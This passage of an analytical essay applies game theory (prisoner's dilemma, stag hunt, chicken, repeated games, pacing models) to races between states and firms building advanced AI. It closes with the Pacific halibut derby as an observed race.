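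Suppose A is 100, B is 20 and x is 0.3, so the product is 16. A cost of 10 then gives the running example. An actor gains 6 points by defecting against a cooperator, which is the 16 minus the cost of 10, and 16 points by defecting against a defector, which is the full value of acceleration. If the cost is 30 instead, T falls to 46, below R, and the game is a stag hunt.

Chicken requires another change. Abraham and colleagues call it unrealistic in their model because it would take implausible conditions, such as a negative cost of acceleration. But they also list as a limitation that c stays the same whether one country accelerates or both do. Suppose c is 10 and a second accelerating country adds another 20 to each country's cost. P then drops from 50 to 30, which puts it below S, as chicken requires.

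| | c = 10 | c = 30 | c = 10, plus 20 if both accelerate |
|---|---|---|---|
| **T** | 66 | 46 | 66 |
| **R** | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| **P** | 50 | 30 | 30 |
| **S** | 34 | 14 | 34 |
| **Game** | Prisoner's dilemma | Stag hunt | Chicken |

The game depends on how much danger the first country to accelerate creates and how much the second adds. If both amounts are below 16, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. If only the first country's amount is above 16, it is a stag hunt, and if only the second country's amount is, it is chicken. If both are above 16, holding back is the dominant strategy, and individual and group rationality don't conflict.

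Two analysts can also agree about the danger but disagree about the game. If c is 30, the game is a stag hunt when the slower country has a 30 percent chance of arriving first. It is a prisoner's dilemma when that chance is only 10 percent, because acceleration is worth 32, more than c. If c is 10, the game becomes a stag hunt when second place is worth 70 instead of 20, because acceleration is worth only 6, less than c.

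A stag hunt doesn't guarantee restraint either. Call the value of acceleration g. A country should hold back only if it believes its rival will do so with a probability greater than g/c. That threshold is about 53 percent when c is 30 and 80 percent when c is 20. In chicken, if neither country can make the other yield, there is an equilibrium in which each holds back with probability 0.4. Both then accelerate 36 percent of the time, and each has an expected payoff of 44.4, less than the 50 from mutual defection in the running example.

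In *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, another RAND author, Root (2026), starts from a bleaker game, a prisoner's dilemma between the United States and China whose equilibrium is mutual sabotage. The prospect of "wonder weapons" and pre-emptive strikes makes the dilemma worse. Cooperation could become possible only when Root adds dangers that accumulate for everyone, such as misuse and the spread of the technology.

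### When only the winner's caution counts

In the RAND model, both countries suffer the full harm from acceleration even if the careful one wins. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) make the danger depend on the winner. Two states compete to build superintelligence, AI that greatly exceeds human ability in nearly all intellectual work. The chance of catastrophe is 15 percent if the winner raced and zero if it paused. A safe win is worth 1, and a catastrophe is a loss of C.

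The paper's formulas show which game two equally capable states face in a winner-takes-all contest. At the lower of the two levels of technological uncertainty it maps, racing is dominant if C is below about 1.6, meaning that a catastrophe is less than 1.6 times as bad as winning is good. The states are then in a prisoner's dilemma. Between 1.6 and 8.9 they are in a stag hunt, and above 8.9 each should pause even if the other races. At the higher level of uncertainty, where cutting safety improves a state's odds less, the boundaries fall to about 0.8 and 2.2.

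When the states are unequal, the leader can end up pausing while the laggard races, an outcome that Roussel and colleagues call "subversion". Suppose the leader would win 88 percent of the time if both chose the same policy, and C is 2. If the leader pauses, racing raises the laggard's chance of winning from 12 to 38 percent, which is worth the risk to a state that would otherwise very likely lose. The leader still does better to pause, because it already has a good chance of winning safely, and racing would endanger that.

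They argue that agreement is becoming more likely because states increasingly recognise the cost of losing control. They cite expert statements, opinion polls and new government safety institutes since 2023. These are evidence of concern, but the model's result depends on how bad a catastrophe looks compared with how good winning looks, and governments may have raised their estimates of both.

### Is a 10 percent risk enough?

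In August 2026 a philosophy teacher posted *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* on the forum LessWrong. The essay is partly a reply to the commentator Hunter Ash, who had argued that an agreement not to build superintelligence could hold only if the probability of doom was "well north of 50%". Doom here means that the winner loses control of its AI.

Cooperating in this model means not building at all. If neither side builds, nothing changes and each gets 0. A side that builds alone gets W if it keeps control and D, a large negative number, if it doesn't. The side that loses to a controlled AI gets −W. If both build, each has an even chance of winning, so the gains and losses from victory cancel out and only the risk of doom remains. With p as the probability of doom,

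T = (1 − p)W − p|D|

R = 0

P = −p|D|

S = −(1 − p)W − p|D|.

T falls below R when p exceeds W/(W + |D|), which is where the prisoner's dilemma turns into a stag hunt. If doom is only as bad as winning is good, the threshold is 50 percent, close to Ash's figure. If doom is nine times as bad, it is 10 percent, and if it is 99 times as bad, 1 percent. With W at 1 and D at −9, the payoffs are:

| | 5% risk of doom | 20% risk of doom |
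|---|---|---|
| **T** | 0.5 | −1.0 |
| **R** | 0 | 0 |
| **P** | −0.45 | −1.8 |
| **S** | −1.4 | −2.6 |

The algebra is right, and it refutes the idea that an agreement needs a risk above 50 percent whatever the stakes. But a risk above the threshold makes an agreement possible without making it easy. At an 11 percent risk, a side should hold back only if it is at least 90 percent sure that the other side will too. At a 20 percent risk, it needs to be at least 44 percent sure. The essay's author accepts that verification and assurance remain the hard part.

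The threshold also depends on how much the people deciding value winning. One commenter on the essay suggested that building superintelligence quickly might decide whether an individual leader dies of old age or lives more or less forever. A leader who believed this would put W closer to |D|, and the threshold would rise towards 50 percent.

Changing other assumptions can move the result in either direction. The model treats only the winner's system as dangerous. If both systems go into use and each has an independent 20 percent chance of causing doom, the risk when both build is 36 percent, P falls to −3.24, and a side does better to hold back even against a rival that builds. The author made a similar point in reply to a comment. On the other hand, racing may make each side more careless. If the risk is 5 percent when one side builds alone but 20 percent when both hurry, T is 0.5, S is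 −1.4 and P is −1.8, which makes the game chicken.

The model also assumes that a rival's success does as much harm as one's own success does good. But RAND's second-place country still receives something, and a state might well benefit from medicines that its rival's AI discovers. Suppose the loser gets 0 instead of −W. The threshold stays at 10 percent, because it depends only on T and R. But below a risk of about 5.3 percent, both sides now expect more from racing than from holding back together, so racing is rational for the group by their own payoffs. The race is a prisoner's dilemma only when the risk is between 5.3 and 10 percent.

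### Leaders who think the risk is small

The assumption that matters most is that both sides estimate the same risk. Suppose doom is nine times as bad as winning is good, and A puts the risk at 20 percent while B puts it at 5 percent. A would hold back if B did, but building is B's dominant choice, and A, who can see this, builds too. One side's optimism is enough to make both build, even though each, by its own estimate, would prefer that nobody did.

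The LessWrong essay points out that the heads of the leading Western AI companies mostly take the danger seriously, but only two of the four it cites gave figures. Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Elon Musk have put the risk at 10 percent or more. Sam Altman of OpenAI has said that it is "not zero", and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has said that it is probably not negligible. Someone who believed the risk was 2 percent could say either of those things, and at nine to one, a 2 percent risk leaves the race a prisoner's dilemma.

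*Why AGI is not like climate change* (2025), a blog post, argues that leaders will stay in a prisoner's dilemma. Overfishing, on this account, starts as a prisoner's dilemma but becomes a stag hunt as stocks shrink and everyone can see that nobody profits from an empty sea. AI capability, by contrast, doesn't run out with use, the decisive contest may happen only once, and rivals cannot see each other's safety failures. Defecting therefore stays attractive as long as leaders believe in the prize, even if it isn't real. The post grants that if racing makes loss of control likely enough, the payoffs move towards a stag hunt. It therefore disagrees little with the LessWrong essay about the mathematics, but the two differ over what the people in charge believe and whether evidence will change their minds in time.

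Racing is individually rational for a leader who sincerely puts the risk at 2 percent. If the leader is making a mistake, it is in that estimate, which may be badly wrong.

The fact that companies and states are racing does not show which game they are in, or that racing serves their interests. Grace (2026), in *AI as a Trojan horse race*, argues that going fast is not clearly good for those who do it, even from a selfish point of view. Mutual defection is an equilibrium of both the prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt, so competitors may be trapped in a race because racing is each one's best move whatever the others do, or only because each expects the others to race.

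### The security dilemma

International relations scholars were arguing about which game a race is long before anyone applied the question to AI. Jervis studied the security dilemma, in which many of the steps that make one state safer make others less safe. Britain needed a large navy to keep its shipping lanes open, but any navy strong enough to do that could also raid other countries' coasts and cut off their trade. Germany had colonies and trade of its own, so it had reason to feel threatened whatever Britain intended.

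Jervis used both the stag hunt and the prisoner's dilemma to study such cases, and one of his footnotes shows how easily planners can fail to distinguish them. In 1903 W. G. Nicholson wrote a British army memorandum on whether to build a railway to Seistan, near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. If Britain built and Russia did not, Britain would gain a considerable advantage at considerable cost. If only Russia built, Britain would be much worse off. If both built, they would have spent a good deal of money to no effect. Nicholson concluded that building was, on balance, the better choice. He never considered what would happen if neither built. Without that payoff, R, nobody could tell whether Britain faced a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt.

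In Jervis's account, fear of being exploited, meaning a low S, drives the security dilemma most strongly. The lower S is, the surer a country needs to be of its rival. In the stag hunt with c at 30, S is 14 and a country needs to be 53 percent sure. If S were −26, with everything else the same, it would need to be 80 percent sure. States that can survive being cheated, because they are large or hard to invade, can wait and see what the other does. After the Napoleonic Wars, Britain could be relaxed about upheavals on the Continent because it was an island, whereas Austria had strong neighbours on every side and so claimed a right to interfere in their affairs.

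The payoffs also depend on weapons. When defence is easier than attack and others can tell defensive weapons from offensive ones, a state can protect itself without alarming its neighbours. Before 1914, European leaders raced because they misjudged the payoffs. They believed that attack had the advantage and that whoever moved first would win quickly, but trenches and machine guns proved them wrong. Jervis suggests that if they had known this, they would have rushed for their own trenches instead of the enemy's territory.

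According to *The Theory of Games and the Problem of International Cooperation*, a political science article from 1983, neither the stag hunt nor the prisoner's dilemma usually captures international conflict well enough, and scholars would learn more by modelling how states enforce agreements with no authority above them. This objection has some force against everything so far in this section, since two choices and four payoffs leave out most of what negotiators argue about.

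### A dilemma of perception

States can also misjudge each other's payoffs. In 1949 the American secretary of state, Dean Acheson, told the Senate that no country had reason to fear the NATO treaty unless it was planning aggression. Jervis quotes the statement as an example of statesmen who assume their own peaceful intentions are obvious and therefore take any objection as proof of hostility.

The psychologist Scott Plous thought the whole nuclear arms race might be based on errors like this. In *Perceptual Illusions and Military Realities*, Plous (1985) drew on a survey of the US Senate, answers from people standing in for the Soviet political elite, and public declarations by both governments. He concluded that the superpowers might be in a "perceptual dilemma" instead of a prisoner's dilemma. In a perceptual dilemma, each side most wants mutual disarmament but believes the other most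 wants to arm alone.

In the stag hunt with c at 30, both actors have a T of 46 and an R of 60, so each would cooperate if it expected the other to. But if each wrongly believes that the other's T is 66, it will think that defecting is the other's dominant choice. Each therefore expects defection, defects in response, and gets 30. Each then sees the other defect, as it predicted, and has no reason to revise its belief. An observer who saw only the choices would take the game for a prisoner's dilemma.

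The evidence for the superpowers is suggestive at best. Senators have an obvious reason to tell a researcher that they would prefer mutual disarmament, and the Soviet answers did not come from Soviet leaders. But the distinction between a perceptual dilemma and a prisoner's dilemma has practical consequences, and Plous (1987) tested one of them experimentally. Participants whose opponent carried on as before kept competing in both dilemmas. When the opponent made disarmament initiatives, participants cooperated significantly more in the perceptual dilemma than in the prisoner's dilemma. The payoffs would lead one to expect this, because a gesture of restraint can correct a false belief about what the other side wants, but a player in a real prisoner's dilemma does better by exploiting it.

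### Racing against one's own aims

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) make perhaps the most ambitious attempt to show that the race to superintelligence is a stag hunt. They accept, for the sake of argument, the two assumptions behind the case for an American race: that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, and that states are rational, well informed and concerned above all with survival. They then argue that these assumptions make racing self-defeating.

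The first danger is war. If superintelligence would let its owner disarm everyone else, including nuclear powers, rivals have reason to stop the project before it succeeds, by sabotage or by force. A state could race without much risk of war only if its rivals did not understand the stakes, if it could keep the project secret, or if its rivals thought they were likely to win. But if rivals did not understand the stakes, there would be no reason to race, and a project that needs enormous data centres is unlikely to stay secret. If rivals thought they were likely to win, the race would be so close that nobody would have time to spare for safety. Spying makes the problem worse, because rivals who can steal the research keep pace, and those who cannot have more reason to attack. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), which builds on this work, adds that a race would make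 a crisis over Taiwan more likely to end in war.

Even a state that avoided war might lose control of the AI it built. A decisive advantage would require the AI to improve too quickly for others to catch up, which would also leave its developers the least time to learn how to control it. Finally, a state that kept control would give enormous power to the few people who ran the project, which might end liberal democracy at home even if the state had raced to protect it from a foreign autocracy.

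Katzke and Futerman conclude that states face a "trust dilemma", their term for a stag hunt. This depends largely on the assumption that states want only to survive. A state that also wants supremacy for its own sake has a higher T, and if T rises above R, the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma again. They take the assumption from advocates of racing, who present racing as a defensive necessity. But they also quote Amodei's call for democracies to use AI to achieve "robust military superiority", which a rival could easily read as more than defence.

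They also argue that verification could be far from perfect, because mutual restraint is so much better than a mutual race. That doesn't follow from the size of the gap alone. How sure a state must be depends on what it loses by racing against a cooperator, R − T, compared with what it loses by holding back against a racer, P − S. It should hold back only if its confidence exceeds

(P − S)/[(P − S) + (R − T)].

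In the stag hunt with c at 30, R exceeds P by 30 and the required confidence is 53 percent. If T is 58, P is 10 and S is −6, R exceeds P by 50, but the required confidence is 89 percent.

Katzke and Futerman's examples differ widely in how sure a state must be that its rival will hold back before it does the same. Their example of a trust dilemma has payoffs of 10 for R, 2 for T, 1 for P and 0 for S, so a state needs to be only 11 percent sure. Elsewhere they imagine that the United States is about to build superintelligence and sees a 10 percent chance of losing control of it. If the United States holds back, it sees a 20 percent chance that China will build superintelligence, which it considers just as bad as losing control, so it builds. It would hold back only if it were more than 90 percent sure that China would not build.

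## Why coordination fails repeatedly, and when repetition helps

Competitors can keep racing year after year, even when all of them say they would like to hold back. Either defection is the only equilibrium, as in a prisoner's dilemma, or the actors are stuck in the worse of two equilibria, as can happen in a stag hunt. In a stag hunt, actors need only a reason to expect cooperation from one another, but in a prisoner's dilemma they would defect even then, so something has to change their payoffs or make defection lead to losses later.

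### Risk dominance

In the stag hunt from the previous section, where T is 46, R is 60, P is 30 and S is 14, an actor should cooperate only if it is more than 53 percent sure that the other will. An actor with no idea what the other will do might treat the other's two choices as equally likely, which falls just short. Cooperating is then worth 37 on average and defecting 38. Game theorists call mutual defection the risk-dominant equilibrium of a stag hunt when, as here,

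T + P > R + S.

In the RAND model that produced these payoffs, the game becomes a stag hunt once the danger, c, passes 16, which makes mutual restraint possible. But defection stays risk-dominant until c reaches 32, so below that level it is still the safer choice for an actor unsure what the other will do.

Instead of treating the other's choices as equally likely, an actor that doesn't know what the other will do can follow a more cautious rule, maximin, and choose the move whose worst possible payoff is highest. Since S is the worst payoff in any stag hunt, an actor following maximin always defects. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that such caution suits games in which the opponent wants the actor to do badly, whereas a fellow stag hunter may be happy to see the actor do well.

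The trap gets worse with more actors. Suppose ten actors face the same payoffs and a single defector spoils the hunt. If each of the other nine has a 50 percent chance of cooperating, the chance that all nine do is 1 in 512. An actor should cooperate only if that chance is above 53 percent, so each of the nine would have to be about 93 percent likely to cooperate.

### What the actors must believe about one another

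The definition of an equilibrium does not specify how actors would reach one. In *Epistemic Conditions for Nash Equilibrium*, Aumann and Brandenburger (1995) asked what actors would have to know for their choices or expectations to be in equilibrium. Knowing something here means giving it a probability of 1.

If each actor is rational, knows its own payoffs and knows what the others will choose, their choices form an equilibrium. No actor needs to know that the others are rational. Usually, though, actors can only assign probabilities to what the others will do. With two actors, those probabilities form an equilibrium if each actor knows both sets of payoffs, knows that the other is rational, and knows what probabilities the other assigns.

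Three or more actors need more than this, partly because A and B may expect different things of C. Everyone's expectations must then be common knowledge, which means that all know them, all know that all know them, and so on without end. Differences in belief must also come only from differences in information. Aumann and Brandenburger give examples showing that equilibrium is not guaranteed if any of these conditions is dropped. The conditions are not necessary, however, since players can also "blunder into" an equilibrium.

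Nothing in these conditions favours the better equilibrium. In the paper's example, Rowena and Colin each choose between two actions. They get 2 each if both pick one action, 1 each if both pick the other, and nothing if they differ. In one situation, each is certain that the other will pick the action worth 1, so each picks it too. Both are rational and predict correctly, although Rowena thinks Colin is as likely to be irrational as rational. Competitors in a race could likewise predict one another's choices correctly and still remain in the worse equilibrium.

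### Why one actor's restraint does not move the group

An actor that holds back alone while the others race gives up P − S, which is 16 in both the running example and the stag hunt. In a prisoner's dilemma, a rival who sees this sacrifice still does best by defecting. David Hume described the problem in the eighteenth century with two farmers, one whose corn is ripe today and one whose corn will be ripe tomorrow. The second farmer could help the first today, but he expects no help in return once the first has his harvest in. So he doesn't help, and both lose their crops.

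In a stag hunt, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, a hunter who sees that his partner has already done his part does best to do his own. The partner can foresee this and go first. Two rational actors who move in turn should therefore have no difficulty cooperating, provided the second can see the first actor's move and the first cannot take it back.

Races often lack both conditions. A company can announce a slowdown without being able to prove it, and can speed up again next month. In a race among ten, even if one company visibly cooperates, each of the others still has eight more to worry about. One actor's restraint changes how the group behaves only if it changes what each actor expects all the others to do.

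### The grim trigger

When a game is repeated, defecting now can reduce a player's later payoffs. How much that loss matters depends on the discount factor, δ, a number between 0 and 1 that measures how much a payoff in the next round is worth now. At δ = 0.9, a payoff of 10 next round is worth 9 now. δ can also represent the probability that there will be a next round.

The simplest way to deter defection with the threat of future punishment is the grim trigger strategy, in which a player cooperates until someone defects, then defects forever. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Nash described this strategy in his comments on Flood and Dresher's report about their hundred-round experiment at RAND.

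Suppose both actors follow it. An actor that always cooperates gets R in every round, which is worth R/(1 − δ) in total. One that defects now gets T once and P in every later round, worth T + δP/(1 − δ). Cooperating is at least as good if

R/(1 − δ) ≥ T + δP/(1 − δ),

which rearranges to

δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

In the running example the threshold is 6/16, or 0.375, because a defector gains 6 once and then loses 10 in every later round. At δ = 0.5, cooperating forever is worth 120 and defecting is worth 116. The threat is credible because, once both expect defection, neither gains by cooperating alone. Thresholds of this size are common in experiments. For example, the payoffs in *Playing Against the Machine* (2026), in which people play against an AI system, give a threshold of 0.35.

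S does not appear in the formula because an actor who is sure that the other follows the grim trigger runs no risk of cooperating alone, but an actor who is unsure does. Suppose each must choose at the outset between the grim trigger and always defecting, with δ at 0.5. Two grim-trigger players get 120 each, and two defectors get 100 each. If they choose differently, the defector gets 116 and the other gets 84.

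These totals make a stag hunt, and defection is risk-dominant because 116 + 100 exceeds 120 + 84. An actor should start by cooperating only if it is at least 80 percent sure the other will. Repetition turns the prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt once δ exceeds 0.375, but the grim trigger becomes risk-dominant only when δ is above about 0.69.

More competitors can raise the threshold. Ivaldi, Jullien and colleagues (2003), in *The Economics of Tacit Collusion*, a report for the European Commission, analysed firms that keep prices high without any explicit agreement. If n identical firms share a profit of π, each gets π/n per period. A firm that slightly undercuts the others takes all of π once, after which a price war leaves it nothing. Keeping the price up pays only if δ is at least 1 − 1/n, which is 0.5 for two firms, 0.67 for three and 0.9 for ten. (Customers, of course, do better when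 the firms fail.)

The number of players matters less in the public goods game than in the price war. If the ten contributors from the earlier example repeat their game, the grim trigger needs a discount factor of at least 0.26, and with a thousand contributors it needs only 0.33. This is because a lone defector never gains more than the 10 it keeps, however many others there are, whereas a firm that cuts its price takes every rival's share. A race for a prize that only one can win is closer to the price war.

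### A known last round

Now suppose that A and B know they will play exactly ten rounds. In the tenth, neither can be punished later, so both defect. In the ninth, both know they will defect in the tenth whatever happens, so cooperating cannot secure future cooperation and both defect then too. The same reasoning, which game theorists call backward induction, applies to every earlier round. Rational actors therefore defect in all ten rounds, however patient they are.

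Critics have attacked the assumptions of backward induction more than its logic. The argument requires each actor to be certain that the other is rational, certain that the other is certain of this, and so on. It also requires each actor to keep expecting defection from an opponent who has cooperated in every round so far.

A little doubt about the other player's strategy is enough to change the result. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a 1982 model by Kreps and colleagues in which one player thinks the other might be following tit for tat, which cooperates first and then copies the opponent's last move. In some equilibria both players cooperate until close to the end, but others have little cooperation. It may also seem unfortunate that cooperation here depends on a player's ignorance.

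### The folk theorem permits failure too

Backward induction starts from a known last round, so actors can't use it when nobody knows which round will be the last. By the folk theorem, if actors are patient enough, an equilibrium can then give them any feasible average payoffs, as long as each gets more than it could guarantee for itself.

In the running example, each actor can guarantee itself 50 by always defecting. Cooperating in every round gives each actor 60, so it can be an equilibrium. Cooperating only in every second round, which gives an average of about 55, can also be an equilibrium if the discount factor δ is at least 0.62 and any departure from the pattern leads to permanent defection. Defecting in every round is an equilibrium for any δ.

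The theorem shows that selfish actors can cooperate without anyone to enforce their agreements, but it gives no reason to expect that they will. Ivaldi and colleagues likewise say that theory identifies the possible equilibria of an industry but does not predict which one will emerge. Repeated failure to coordinate in a race therefore does not prove that the competitors are impatient or irrational.

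### Races end, and defection can stay hidden

The grim trigger works only if the game continues after a defection, but a race ends when someone wins or disaster strikes. If it ends after each round with probability h, and nothing after the end depends on who cooperated, the effective discount factor is δ(1 − h). With δ at 0.95 and a 70 percent chance of ending, that is 0.285, below the required 0.375. Cooperation is possible only if the chance of ending is at most about 60 percent. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), the chance is 20 percent from the fifth round on, so players will usually have more rounds in which to punish a defection.

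Cooperation can also collapse long before the finish. Suppose the chance that the game ends after each round is 10 percent now, but everyone knows that it will rise to 70 percent in round 20 and stay there. Both actors will defect from round 20 on. They will then defect in round 19 too, because there is no future cooperation to protect, and by backward induction the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Cooperation fails now even though today's discount factor, 0.95 × 0.9 = 0.855, would be more than enough to sustain it if that factor lasted. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, which credits the general argument to Becker and Cudd, doubts that real actors could calculate such a date and trust one another to have made the same calculation. That doubt seems fair for AI, where forecasts of the decisive milestones differ by years.

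A second difficulty is that rivals may not see a defection at once. If they discover it only after L rounds, the defector collects T in each of those rounds before the punishment starts. The condition then becomes

δᴸ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

With δ at 0.855, the left side is 0.391 after six rounds and 0.334 after seven. So cooperation in the running example survives a lag of six rounds but fails at seven. Without the 10 percent chance of ending, it would survive a lag of up to 19 rounds.

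Even this is too optimistic for many races, because it assumes that the defector returns to equal terms once the others respond. A firm that has secretly raced for six months has a six-month lead, and may keep it. Suppose the lead is worth 2 points a round for as long as the race lasts, so the defector gets 52 under punishment instead of 50. The threshold discount factor then rises to 6/14, or 0.43, and cooperation fails at a lag of six rounds instead of seven. If the lead is worth 10 points or more, the defector does at least as well under punishment as under cooperation, and no discount factor is high enough to sustain cooperation.

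The time available to respond to cheating can also shrink while an agreement is in force. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models two countries that pause AI development under inspection while their stocks of computing power keep growing. A follower that secretly resumed development at the start of the pause would need 12 months to reach the leader's frozen position, but one that resumed two years later would need only 5.7 months. Deterring cheating takes more monitoring as the time to respond shrinks.

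In Gan's example, the agreement can last about 19 months. After that, the follower could catch up in less than 6.9 months, and deterrence costs more than either country gains from cooperating. Halving the cost of monitoring extends the agreement to almost 32 months, and doubling it makes the agreement impossible from the outset. These figures depend on assumed inputs, but the example shows a practical difficulty for long pauses, because inspections that suffice in the first year may be inadequate in the third. Mutual racing remains an equilibrium even when the agreement could hold.

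### A race against a safety threshold

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, built a model in which past choices accumulate, unlike a repeated game, where every round offers the same payoffs. Two firms choose at every moment how fast to develop, from 0 (pausing) to 1 (racing). A firm's capability is the sum of all its past development, so a firm keeps its lead until the other has developed faster for long enough to catch up.

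A safety threshold, which could represent progress in alignment research, rises at a fixed speed g between 0 and 1. There is no danger while the more capable firm is at or below the threshold. When that firm is above it, both firms face a hazard, which is the chance per unit of time of a disaster that ends all profits. The hazard stays the same or grows as the leading firm moves further above the threshold, and it continues during a pause until the threshold catches up.

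Until then, a firm with capability A whose rival has capability B earns profit at the rate

exp(αA − βB), with α > β > 0.

A firm's own progress raises its profit at rate α, and its rival's progress lowers it at rate β. Two tied firms that advance together therefore both become more profitable.

Fudenberg and Koh compare two patterns of behaviour, racing and pacing. In racing, both firms always develop at full speed. In pacing, two tied firms advance to the threshold and then move with it at speed g. If they are slightly above the threshold, they pause until it reaches them. A firm that is behind races to catch up, while the leader takes the path that is best for itself.

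A firm that slows from full speed to g gives up profit growth of (1 − g)α. If its rival slows too, the firm gets back (1 − g)β, because the rival's slower progress reduces its profit by less. Slowing together therefore costs each firm only (1 − g)(α − β). The costs of slowing alone and slowing together are the boundaries between the model's three regions. The effective hazard in the table is the constant hazard that would give racing from the threshold the same value as the actual hazard, which may rise.

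| Effective hazard | With α = 2, β = 1, g = 0.5 | Which pattern is an equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| Below (1 − g)(α − β) | Below 0.5 | Only racing |
| Between the two boundaries | 0.5 to 1 | Both racing and pacing |
| Above (1 − g)α | Above 1 | Only pacing |

In these equilibria, the firms respond only to current capabilities and the current safety threshold. In the lowest region, individual and group rationality do not conflict for the firms. Each expects more from racing together than from pacing together, because the profits outweigh a hazard that harms the firms only by ending those profits, though the rest of the world may prefer that they pace.

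In the middle region, both firms prefer pacing, but each still does best to race against a rival that always races. One of Fudenberg and Koh's examples shows why slowing down by itself does not help. The effective hazard is 0.9, and one firm has a small lead and is exactly on the safety threshold. If it races at once, its expected profit is 0.3448 for each unit of current profit. If it slows to the speed of safety until its rival draws level, and both then race, it gets 0.3396, because the safe interval is worth less than the lead it gives up.

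The same slowdown would be worth about 0.370, rather than 0.3396, if the rival also slowed down after catching up. The leader acts the same way in both cases, so the rival's later choice determines whether the slowdown was a mistake.

The model contains no prisoner's dilemma between pacing and racing as long as each firm sees the other's capability immediately. Permanent pacing from a tie on the threshold can be an equilibrium whenever both firms like it at least as much as racing. A firm that speeds up gains no lead before its rival can react, so it has little reason to defect. Fudenberg and Koh show that a grim trigger, under which both firms pace until one deviates and then both race forever, can also sustain pacing when the hazard is not too high.

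Faster safety progress, a higher hazard and more patience all favour pacing. But a leader that starts far beyond the threshold loses more than it gains by waiting for safety to catch up, so it races even under the pacing strategy.

Hidden progress can bring back the prisoner's dilemma. In an extension of the model, a firm deploys its new capabilities after a lag, and they become visible, profitable and dangerous only then. During the lag, the firm can build a lead without its rival knowing. If the hazard is in the middle range, pacing survives only if the lag is short enough. Pacing survives any lag if the hazard is above the upper boundary of that range, and never survives if it is below the lower boundary.

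In the model, with the same numbers and a constant hazard of 0.9 above the threshold, pacing is worth 0.400 to each firm, while speeding up is worth 0.345 if the rival notices at once. If the rival takes longer to notice, speeding up becomes the better choice once the lag is long enough for a secretly racing firm to raise its profit about 84 percent above what pacing would have brought. The rival eventually responds, but by then the lead is permanent. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that firms could gain by committing to reveal internal progress before deployment, for instance to an outside evaluator.

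The model has only two firms, with the same profit function. Unlike in Gan's models, a firm cannot shift effort from capability to safety, because safety advances at its own speed whatever the firms do. Disaster costs the firms only their future profits, and Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier if firms also counted the losses to society. Both firms know the hazard and where the threshold lies, so the model excludes the problem of an optimist who thinks the danger is small. In the middle region, the theory does not determine which equilibrium the firms will reach.

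### When a firm doubts its rival's rationality

A firm may also suspect that its rival will keep racing whatever happens. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) studies this in an earlier model of two firms, where a firm that stops developing cannot restart. The hazard lasts until both have stopped, and each firm learns only after a random delay that the other has stopped.

If both firms are known to be rational, stopping first can be worthwhile even when the rival is slow to notice. In the paper's numerical example, both firms stopping now is worth 10 to each, while both racing forever is worth about 1.2. If the average wait for a disaster during the race is one unit of time, stopping first is worthwhile when the rival's average delay in noticing is shorter than 15 units, because even a 6 percent chance that the rival notices and stops before disaster is enough. With longer delays, racing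 forever is an equilibrium, and disaster is certain.

Suppose instead that each firm sees only about an 8 percent chance that its rival is rational, and expects an irrational rival never to stop. If the average delay is 3 units, stopping immediately and racing forever are both equilibria for two rational firms. If the delay is 1 unit, only racing forever remains an equilibrium. If it is half a unit, racing forever is no longer an equilibrium.

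Better information does harm in the middle of that range because it reduces what a firm loses by waiting. A firm that will soon learn whether its rival has stopped would rather keep racing until it finds out, and if both firms do this, neither stops. When news arrives faster still, a firm is willing to stop first because a rational rival will quickly follow. The 8 percent is an extreme level of distrust, and the delays are illustrative. But in this example, an inspection system that cut the average delay from 3 units to 1 would remove the only equilibrium in which the firms stop.

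## Three observed races: halibut fishing, high-frequency trading and frontier AI

Nobody publishes the payoffs of a real race, but observers can see what the competitors do, some of what they lose by racing, and sometimes what happens when the rules change. Rule changes are the most informative, because if the same people stop racing once speed no longer gives them an advantage, their incentives explain the race better than greed or short-sightedness does. Halibut fishing has had such a change, stock trading has had only partial ones, and frontier AI, the development of the most capable models, has so far had mostly promises.

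### The halibut derby

Boats catch Pacific halibut on long lines of baited hooks off Alaska and British Columbia. A joint commission of the United States and Canada has regulated the fishery since the 1920s. For decades it limited each area's total catch and closed the season once the fleet reached the limit. This solved the problem of Hardin's pasture, because the boats together could no longer take more than the commission thought the stock could bear. But no boat had its own share of the limit, and each kept whatever it landed before the closure. The fishers therefore competed to catch as much as they could before the season closed, in a contest they called a derby.

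A captain's best response was to catch fish faster than the others, with a bigger boat, more hooks and more crew. Tullock's contest describes this well if an actor's share of the total effort equals its share of the catch instead of its chance of winning. Ten equal boats together spend 90 percent of the catch's value to divide up fish they could have had for almost nothing, like the ten actors in the earlier example. A captain who held back alone would not have saved any halibut, because the rest of the fleet would have kept fishing up to the limit.

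In British Columbia the halibut season shrank from 65 days in 1980 to 6 days in 1990. The Canadian government had already capped the number of licences at 435 in 1979, so the season shrank because licence holders fished harder, not because many new competitors entered. Alaska had no such cap, and by the early 1990s boats in its main halibut areas were taking the year's catch in two or three openings of about a day each.

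The race for halibut was visibly wasteful. Crews worked around the clock, tangled their lines with other boats' and abandoned gear they had no time to haul in. If a storm arrived on opening day, a captain had to sail into it or lose much of the year's income. Processors received a year's supply within days and had to freeze most of it, although fresh halibut sold for more.

Canada introduced individual quotas in 1991, after most licence holders voted for them, and the United States followed in 1995. The total catch limit remained, but each quota holder could now catch a fixed percentage of it at any time in a season of about eight months. Holders who waited no longer lost catch to other boats, so there was nothing to gain from fishing first. Casey, Dewees and colleagues (1995), in *The Effects of Individual Vessel Quotas in the British Columbia Halibut Fishery*, found that the share of the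 catch sold fresh rose from about 42 to 94 percent. In Alaska, the number of boats landing halibut fell from about 3,400 to 2,000 in the first year.

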